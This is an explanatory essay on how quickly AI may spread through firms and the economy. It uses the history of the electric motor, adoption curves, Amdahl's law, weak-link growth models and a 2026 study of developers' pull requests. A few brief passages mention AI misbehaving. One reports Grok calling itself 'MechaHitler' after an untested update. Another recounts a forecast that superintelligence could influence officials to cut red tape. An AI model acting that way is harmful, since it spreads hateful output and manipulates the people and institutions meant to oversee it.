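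The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because separate motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity as a motor shared by a group, whose machines rarely all needed full power at once. But unit drive let owners remove all the overhead shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily, run cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter roofs. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said that he would have installed it even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

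Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. According to David, they took roughly two decades from 1899 to reach half of that capacity. Homes were also slow to adopt electricity, and only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's paper, gives several reasons for the delay. Owners did not want to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked, so the best electric factories first appeared in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Factories that added motors often kept their old engines and shafts, which then stood idle. Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and they learned by building one after another. Electricity also became cheaper after 1914.

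Once the gains began, they came fairly quickly. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by about 12% from 1909 to 1919 and by 72% from 1919 to 1929, according to Devine's figures. The summary of David's paper links about half of the faster growth in productivity (measured against capital as well as labour) to electric motors, and the rest to changes such as continuous production and shift work.

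Factory owners waited about 40 years for most of the benefit of the electric motor, then got much of it within ten. This makes the motor better evidence for a long delay than for gradual effects. Even so, ten years gave firms and workers far longer to adjust than a sudden impact would, which would take months or a few years.

### How long did other technologies take?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

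The average delay of 45 years supports Narayanan and Kapoor, while the trend toward shorter delays supports those who expect AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. Both figures measure how long a technology took to reach a country, not how fast it spread once it arrived. Much of that delay may not apply to AI, because a company can offer a new model in most countries on the same day. But law firms and hospitals still need time to change how they work.

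Farmers could switch to hybrid corn without rebuilding anything, and it gave them about 15% more corn from the same land with the same equipment. Yet Beck writes in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify* that the first company to sell hybrid seed opened in 1926, and farmers in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the United States, did not plant 90% of their crop with it until 1945. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers to find out why it had spread so slowly. Seed companies had to grow and deliver a physical product, which AI companies do not, but the example suggests that even an easy switch can take many years.

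Adoption can also come well before any measured benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point. Microsoft's *AI at work* cites the idea to support the view that slow organisations hold AI back more than weak models do.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It moves ten of them to work on new procedures and staff training, so output falls to 90 units. Official statistics show a 10% fall in productivity because they mostly do not count the new procedures as output. If the changes later raise output to 120 units, the statistics show a large gain, but they overstate it because they leave out the earlier investment.

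The J-curve means weak productivity figures in the first years are poor evidence that a technology has failed. They are not evidence that it will succeed either, since a company that spent money on useless software would see the same dip.

### How fast can adoption rise?

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

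Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year t, m is the year in which half of them have adopted it, and b sets the speed of adoption. Adoption starts slowly because few people have seen the technology work, speeds up as people learn from one another, and slows as fewer are left to persuade. The share grows at a yearly rate of b × F × (1 − F), which peaks at b/4 when F is one half.

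Going from 10% to 50% takes ln(9)/b years, or about 2.2/b, and going from 50% to 90% takes just as long, so the spread from 10% to 90% takes about 4.39/b years.

| Time from 10% to 90% | b | Steepest rise, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.20 | 55 |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 22 |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 11 |
| 20 years | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| 31 years | 0.14 | 3.5 |

The last row roughly fits the electric motor. A curve that passes through 5% in 1899 and 78% in 1929 has a b of about 0.14 and reaches half in 1920, which agrees with David's account. The curve gives 18% for 1909, when the real share was 25%.

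The adoption curve stays smooth even if the capability appears overnight. If a company released an AI tomorrow that could do all of an accountant's work, accounting firms would still adopt it one after another. If adoption took ten years, most firms would have time to retrain staff or let people retire. If it took two years, the share of firms using the AI would rise from 25% to 75% in a single year, and many accountants would lose their jobs before they could prepare for other work. Both sides of the debate could accept that adoption follows this kind of curve and still disagree about b, the speed of adoption.

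How long AI takes to spread through a whole economy also depends on when each industry starts. Suppose AI spreads through ten equally large industries one after another, taking two years in each. It would then take 16 years to go from 10% to 90% of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different sectors at different times. People in one industry could still experience a sudden change while the national figures rose gradually.

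The formula counts a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large motor as a full adopter, even though the factory had hardly changed and gained little. It also treats b as fixed, but the main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could raise b as it improves.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Aschenbrenner expects AI to learn on the job and use a company's existing software. If he is right, companies will not have to rebuild their offices or redesign their procedures first, so AI could spread faster. Suppose AI is on course to go from 10% to 90% of firms in ten years, reaching 50% after five. If a new model then makes the rate of spread, b, five times as large, AI will reach 90% in one more year instead of five.

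The AI Futures Project argues in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that much weaker AI already avoids the usual delays. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a tool from the health-records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

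The AI Futures Project considers these examples out of date. To use a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a large sum, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot to check it, often without asking the hospital. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

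Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association with a very different result. Most doctors used AI for something, often for tasks such as writing up dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% probably depends largely on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. Neither figure shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of the AI's answer.

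The AI Futures Project also thinks that the boldest users will set the pace. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group says nobody had tested. The company took it offline briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The example shows that some companies release unreliable AI and that customers may keep using it, but a bank may be less willing to accept similar behaviour from software that approves loans.

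The AI Futures Project's forecast does not depend on most firms adopting AI quickly. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can apply a new one to research immediately. If that research produced superintelligence, they could use it to overcome delays elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group admits that factories would be harder to change because they need robots and new equipment, but it expects AI to help with that too.

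The AI Futures Project's best argument concerns learning. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the two decades that self-driving cars needed, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. The project attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example, and sees no reason why AI must always be less efficient than people. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a teenager has had many years to learn how roads and people behave before the first driving lesson. But AI models also learn a great deal before they start any particular job.

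If AI could learn as efficiently as a good new employee, tacit knowledge would be a much smaller obstacle. New employees pick up unwritten rules by watching colleagues and asking questions. Such an AI could do the same, and the company could then run many copies of it.

### What would still slow it down?

Even with fast learning, organisations would still be accountable for an AI's mistakes. A hospital has to answer for a tumour its AI misses, and a bank for a loan its AI illegally refuses, so both will probably want a person to check the AI's decisions. The speed of adoption then depends partly on how many decisions a person can check in a day. A company could instead accept the risk of unchecked decisions and insure against it, but insurers would need records of how often the AI makes costly mistakes, and those records come from using it.

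Regulation may slow AI down for similar reasons. A more capable model might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see whether it helped. Some of the waiting comes from biology and some from rules that governments could change.

An old company may also change more slowly than an old factory. According to the summary of David's paper, a building eventually wears out and must be replaced, but a company's records and procedures can last indefinitely. Nothing forces the company to redesign them at any particular time. A new company that starts with AI has no such procedures to replace, like the growing industries that built the first fully electric factories.

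Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their forecast as AI has improved. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to arrive over "decades, not months or years". The pair have also applied their reasoning in 2026 essays on why AI has not automatically made legal services cheaper and why it has not replaced software engineers, which are listed in AI as Normal Technology's *The newsletter at a glance*.

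On 10 November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani launched a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, or STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a general-purpose technology that could transform society and bring broad benefits.
- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit that transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
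- Existing institutions provide stability during the change, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one of them, and the ability to withstand and recover from harm is the most neglected.

Kapoor and the other founders of STABL disagree with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also disagree with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. For example, some people predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. The founders agree that trials are slow but ask how to make them faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to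 self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

If STABL succeeded in reforming drug trials or the rules on legal advice, AI would spread faster in those fields than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity implies. Their forecast of decades therefore depends on how quickly governments and professions choose to act, as well as on the technology.

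### What evidence could settle

Some of what is in dispute can be measured. In his talk, Narayanan matches a kind of evidence to each stage: benchmarks for models, "uplift" studies for products, surveys for early adoption and economic statistics for wider change. An uplift study tests how much better professionals do realistic work with AI than without it. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that such studies usually found modest benefits, and that AI mostly helped professionals rather than replacing them.

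A company could test Aschenbrenner's claim by giving an AI agent the same job for several months and recording whether it makes fewer mistakes over time. If the agent improved as fast as a new employee, without engineers retraining it or rewriting its instructions, tacit knowledge would no longer be a strong reason to expect a delay of decades. If it kept making the same mistakes, firms would still need engineers to adapt it to each workplace.

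Researchers could also compare new companies with old ones. If firms built around AI from the start took customers from older rivals within a few years, the boldest adopters would be determining how fast the economy changes, as the AI Futures Project expects. If the new firms met the same delays, the cause would more likely be regulation, customers' lack of trust or the limits of the AI itself than old habits.

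Early adoption figures give a rough estimate of b. While a technology has few users, its share grows by a factor of about exp(b) each year. If a small share doubles every year, b is about 0.69, and if b stayed constant, the technology would go from 10% to 90% adoption in a little over six years. But early enthusiasts can badly distort this estimate, as ChatGPT's first two months show. Hours of use would give a better estimate than user counts.

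Nobody has built superintelligence, so surveys of today's firms cannot show whether it could persuade governments to drop their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, they expect much of its power to depend on what people let it do.

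## Could the effects stay small and then come all at once?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual because slow steps, such as checking its answers or waiting for a regulator, hold it back. The same reasoning can also support a prediction of sudden change. If a few of these steps hold back most of the benefit, the benefit will stay small while they remain and could then arrive quickly once AI takes over the last of them.

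### Why the last step matters most

Suppose a consulting report takes a team 100 hours and the client needs every part of it. If AI does half the work instantly, the report takes 50 hours and the team can write twice as many. In general, if AI cuts a share *s* of the time to zero, the team works faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

Computer engineers know a version of this formula as Amdahl's law. The speed-up is twofold when AI does 50% of the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the team's output, just as going from 0% to 50% does.

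If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the team would write twice as many reports after five years and ten times as many after nine. In the tenth year, the team would have no work left to do. Slow early growth is weak evidence that later growth will be slow, because after five years nobody could tell from the team's output whether AI would soon get stuck at 60% or go on to do everything.

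But AI takes time to do its share of the work, *s*. If it does that share *k* times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Automating the last 1% of the work hardly matters if AI is ten times as fast as people, but it makes the whole process 11 times faster if AI is 1,000 times as fast. A sudden jump at the end therefore requires AI to be far faster than people at every step, including those that are mostly waiting, such as a drug trial.

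AI also saves less time if somebody has to check its work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan compared two kinds of AI agent that are both 70% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. The other fails unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, so a person has to check all its work. His team found that the accuracy of leading models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five to ten percentage points.

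### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists call two tasks complements when more of one cannot easily make up for less of the other. A restaurant with ten times as many cooks cannot serve many more meals if it has the same number of waiters. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and each one is essential.

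Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, build a model of the economy on this idea. In its simplest form, total output *Y* depends on the amount of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that machines can do without limit adds nothing to the sum in brackets. Total output still cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task, which Jones and Tonetti call a weak link.

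They then calculate how much output would grow if machines could do some tasks without limit and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *s* of today's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, this is the speed-up formula again, with a share of costs in place of a share of time.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
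|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, taken as a third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of costs | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Recent estimates of how easily firms replace labour with machines range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and σ should be no higher than these estimates. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on them as they became cheaper. These figures support a σ below 1, but near full automation the result depends heavily on its exact value.

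The economist William Baumol described a related effect, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories have become far more productive. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. Work that improves slowly therefore takes up a growing share of spending and holds back overall growth. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

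In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, the economy approaches full automation in the long run. Machines get better at each task without limit as they gather data, and automation keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect. But the model assumes that no task is permanently beyond machines, which is the point in dispute.

### How suddenly would growth explode?

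An earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how long this might take. They find that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This share falls to 57% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is set at 0.1. Machines raised output mainly by taking over more tasks, since the gains from improving at old ones were soon limited by weak links, the tasks that lagged behind. The estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when.

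In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. The simulation has three possible endings: people keep 3% of the tasks forever, their share shrinks without reaching zero, or machines eventually take over everything. Growth finally falls to a low rate in the first case and explodes in the last. But the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so economic statistics from the early decades could not show which one the economy was on.

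Their second simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model is no longer realistic by then. For example, it leaves out scarce materials, which can stop growth altogether in Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024).

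Even in the faster simulation, growth runs at several times its usual rate for about two decades before the explosion, which would give governments an obvious warning.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out much of what could make AI different. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where success is most profitable. He also suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers could grow quickly with investment, and treating ideas about AI separately so that the model could represent AI improving itself. His point about research is persuasive, because a scarce task becomes more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper. But a large reward does not guarantee success. For decades, the cost of caring for old people has given inventors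 a strong reason to automate that work, and people still do most of it.

### When quality matters more than speed

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains how the economist Michael Kremer later used the accident to describe work in which one bad step can ruin everything. He multiplied the quality of the steps: *Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth is worthless, the whole result is worthless.

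Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who gives one task to a machine can spend more time on the others. Suppose a woman researches and writes reports, the quality of each task equals the share of her day she spends on it, and the report's quality is the product of the two. If she divides her day equally, the report's quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A free machine that researches at a quality of only 0.3 does that task worse than she did, but it lets her write all day, so the report's quality rises to 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. If the machine improves to 0.8, so does the report. Gans and Goldfarb therefore find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and they think forecasts that average the risk to each task overstate job losses.

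Now suppose the machine can also write, again with a quality of 0.8. Without her, it would produce reports of quality 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so she adds 0.16. If employing her costs the firm the equivalent of 0.1, it keeps her. But once the machine reaches 0.89 at both tasks, she adds slightly less than 0.1 and loses her job. Jobs can therefore disappear suddenly even if the machine improves smoothly and output doesn't jump. In this case the reports get worse, falling from 0.89 to about 0.79, because the firm prefers to save her pay.

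AI can also become more useful all at once when it no longer has to stop for a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. AI can complete several steps in a row, which they call a chain. Suppose AI can do every step of a nine-step job except the fifth. A person has to understand what it did in the first four, do the fifth and hand the work back. If AI learns the fifth step, it can do all nine in one chain, and a person only has to check the final result. The model therefore predicts that productivity will not rise in a straight line as AI improves.

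### Would many jobs reach the last task together?

One firm may automate its last step suddenly, but the economy will change more gradually if the last step differs from job to job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models this with a formula like the one for an AI agent that must get every step right. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job consists of τ essential tasks drawn at random, AI can do the whole job with probability β^τ, so it can do simple jobs much earlier than complex ones. For example, when AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do 59% of jobs with five essential tasks, 12% of those with 20 and 0.5% of those with 50.

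The formula also gives some support to the opposite view. As the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 99%, the share of 20-task jobs it can do rises from 12% to 82%. If AI gained one percentage point of tasks a year, people would have nine years to adjust, but if it gained five points a year, they would have less than two years.

The assumption that each job's tasks are drawn at random matters even more. Many jobs may depend on the same few abilities, such as learning from experience over several months or noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. If one of these is the last ability AI lacks in thousands of occupations, a single advance could let it do them all. The argument for a sudden finish is much weaker if the missing abilities are as different as wiring an old house and negotiating a merger, because each would need its own solution.

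The gains from automation also depend partly on whether people can move to the work that remains. Suppose 100 people work on ten equally large tasks, all needed in fixed amounts. If AI takes over nine of the tasks, output can rise tenfold if all 90 displaced workers move to the tenth, but it does not rise at all if none of them can do it. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, slow movement between tasks likewise makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck. The time needed to retrain workers could therefore delay a sudden gain in output even after AI had made it possible.

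How well the remaining work pays depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating the simple parts of an occupation leaves work that fewer people can do, which raises their pay. Automating the expert parts lets more people compete for the work, so pay tends to fall. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in *The Remainder Effect* that employers' job advertisements asked for more detailed skills after automation, which suggests that moving into the remaining work is often difficult.

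Wages could collapse before AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require. Once there are enough machines that can do enough of the tasks, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, even though some tasks still need people. In their simulations of AGI within five or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages fall sharply and later recover as firms invest in more machines, which makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh assume the dates, so the results do not show how soon any of this will happen.

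### New work and protected work

New technologies have often created new jobs, but a sufficiently general AI could take those over too. Korinek and Suh argue that most new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, requires deciding what you want, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

People might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of them, even when machines could do all the work. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that few customers will pay extra for something just because a person made it, and compares this demand to the market for hand-carved souvenirs.

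That may be true of souvenirs, but the law can require human judges whether or not people prefer them. A required step can also delay far more work than the step itself involves. If a court must approve every large merger and only people may be judges, AI cannot finish a merger faster than the court can hear the case. But if AI could already do a judge's work, parliament could abruptly remove this bottleneck with one vote.

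### The work between tasks

Narayanan predicts that people will keep an essential part of most cognitive jobs even if AI can do every task in them. He wrote on his Substack account, aisnakeoil, in September 2026 that "even 100% task automation in most cognitive jobs" would not cause any kind of discontinuity. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the "interstitial tasks" in between, which are essential but hard to define. For example, a computer can do a complicated calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

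In his July talk, Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. He estimated that writing code was originally about a third of the work. If AI reduced the time for that third to zero, an engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much as before, according to the speed-up formula. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may even grow as code becomes easier to produce, which would reduce the gain further.

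He also asks people to imagine dividing their own job into well-defined tasks and automating each one. He suspects that most would say something was missing (quoted in Willison, 2025). He suggests that other people's jobs look easier to divide because outsiders do not see the details.

Narayanan's claim may be true by definition. If a "task" is anything that people can specify, then AI could do every task and people would still have the work they could not specify. The important question is how much of a job's time that work takes. If it takes 30%, AI can make the whole job at most about 3.3 times as fast. If it shrinks to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times.

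People may not need to spell out how work is done for AI to learn it, either. Language models learned to translate idioms from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* points out that experts have repeatedly said machines could not do certain things, including work that depends on unwritten knowledge, and that technology has proved them wrong. Another reason Narayanan expects people to remain involved is that they need to stay in control. But this is partly a recommendation, and a company under pressure from competitors might ignore it. He makes an exception for AI research itself, where he thinks a process that ran without people could upset the balance of control.

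theahura takes the opposite view and thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything that people can. If AI cannot yet do some kind of work, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. AI would do any job that it did better than people, including every new job that automation created. If AI can do everything better, no jobs are left.

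The conclusion follows only if AI is cheaper as well as better. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine can do a task at lower cost, so people could keep some work while computing power was scarce, though perhaps at low pay. The argument also doesn't establish how quickly AI would take over. AI might learn to do everything over 50 years, one occupation after another, in which case theahura would be right about the outcome but the change would be gradual.

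### How to tell which view is right

A good test would be to count all the hours that people spend on the same kind of project as AI improves, including planning, checking and talking to clients. Suppose a project takes 100 hours at first and 50 a year later. If Narayanan is right, the total might fall to 35, 31 and 30 hours over the next three years, because people would still have to do the work between tasks. If AI can learn that work too, the total might keep halving, to 25, 12 and 6. The first year looks the same in both cases, so researchers would have to keep counting for several years.

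Total output and average pay would be less informative. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, output looks the same for decades whether or not people keep some tasks for ever. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, average pay per remaining job need not collapse as automation nears completion, because total pay and the number of jobs shrink together. People still working could earn well after almost everyone else had lost their job.

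Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their longer forecasts for AGI if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Either could be a useful early warning. But automating half of a process can at most double its speed, so governments would also need to know how quickly AI was automating the other half.

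Firms could test whether the remaining human work is necessary. Where mistakes do little damage, a firm could leave people out of a random sample of projects and compare the results with those of the rest. If the results were worse, people would be adding something that AI could not. If they were just as good, people would be in the process only because of habit or regulation, and firms could quickly remove them if the rules changed or a bolder competitor did so first.

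## What has AI changed in firms, jobs and output so far?

By mid-2026, about one in five American firms used AI. In programming, where AI is most advanced, developers were producing much more code but only somewhat more finished software. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found small effects on jobs and productivity. Spending on building AI showed up much more clearly in national economic statistics than the benefits of using it.

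### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it then widened the question to AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only for bookkeeping could now answer yes, so the earlier figures are not comparable with the later ones.

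Asked the new question, 18% of firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. If every firm eventually adopts AI along the S-shaped curve described earlier, adoption at that pace would rise from 10% to 90% of firms in a little over ten years. This estimate is rough, because rounding either figure by half a percentage point changes it by years.

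Firms have also become good at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and about that share did. A sudden rush to adopt AI would have surprised many of them.

Other ways of counting give higher figures. When the Census Bureau's researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees, the 18% rose to 32%, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably worked for firms that told the Census Bureau they did not use it, since an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

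This is also why AI use spreads faster than firms reorganise work around it. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up her emails needs no budget, training or new procedures. Her firm may then count as an AI user, although it serves its clients exactly as before. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

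### Why sales of AI have outrun measured output

Carollo and colleagues also find that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now produce a noticeable part of the software industry's output. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Even if all those sales were in the United States, they would equal only about a third of 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP), which is more than $30 trillion. A company's sales can therefore multiply several times without visibly changing GDP.

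The way statisticians calculate GDP widens the gap. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for a year of an AI service. The AI company records $1,000 of revenue whether or not the firm benefits. But GDP counts only final goods and services, and the subscription is a cost of producing legal advice, so GDP rises only if the firm provides more advice, or advice that statisticians recognise as better.

Some of AI's benefits don't appear in economic statistics. A man who uses a free chatbot to understand his tenancy agreement may save a lawyer's fee, but GDP barely includes what he gained and may even fall because he did not pay the lawyer. Fast-growing AI revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be useful, but it is a poor measure of how much more the economy produces.

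### Ten months to double the code

Software is a good test of the gradual view because AI is already strong at programming and few laws restrict its use there. Programmers' tools also record who changed what and when. Developers start using AI at different times, so researchers can compare those who have started with colleagues who have not.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before adding it to the product. The company encouraged staff to experiment with AI tools and did not limit their spending on them.

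The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. They accounted for anything that affected the whole company, such as holidays or the target itself, by comparing these developers with others whose AI use did not change in the same months.

Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a rise of 109%. Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46% at the level of use reached by April. Two stricter methods, which compare each user only with developers who had not yet started, put the increase at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the estimates differ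 enough that its size is uncertain.

Setting the target had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, kept rising as the developer used it more, and had doubled after about nine months. It is hard to say whether better models caused any of this increase. Anthropic released three new models during the study, and programmers widely regarded two of them as large advances. But when the researchers ran the same test as if a model had been released in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found as large an effect as for the real releases. The study therefore found no clear sign of a capability threshold, but could not rule one out.

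A developer under pressure to meet a target might split one change into two. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers added new features and fixed bugs at a faster rate than they did routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The additional code created a bottleneck in review. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people who reviewed them grew by only half, so the company handed much of the reviewing to AI.

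| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Both sides can find support in this. Human review slowed the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. But the company changed a long-established procedure within months, with no regulator to stop it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but other damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands, could take years to appear.

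The company's experience also resembles the history of the electric motor, whose benefits came first in new factories. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in parts of the code started since 2022. In older parts, the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

He and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for the industry, because few companies are as enthusiastic about AI or as willing to pay for it. Spending on one of the two AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

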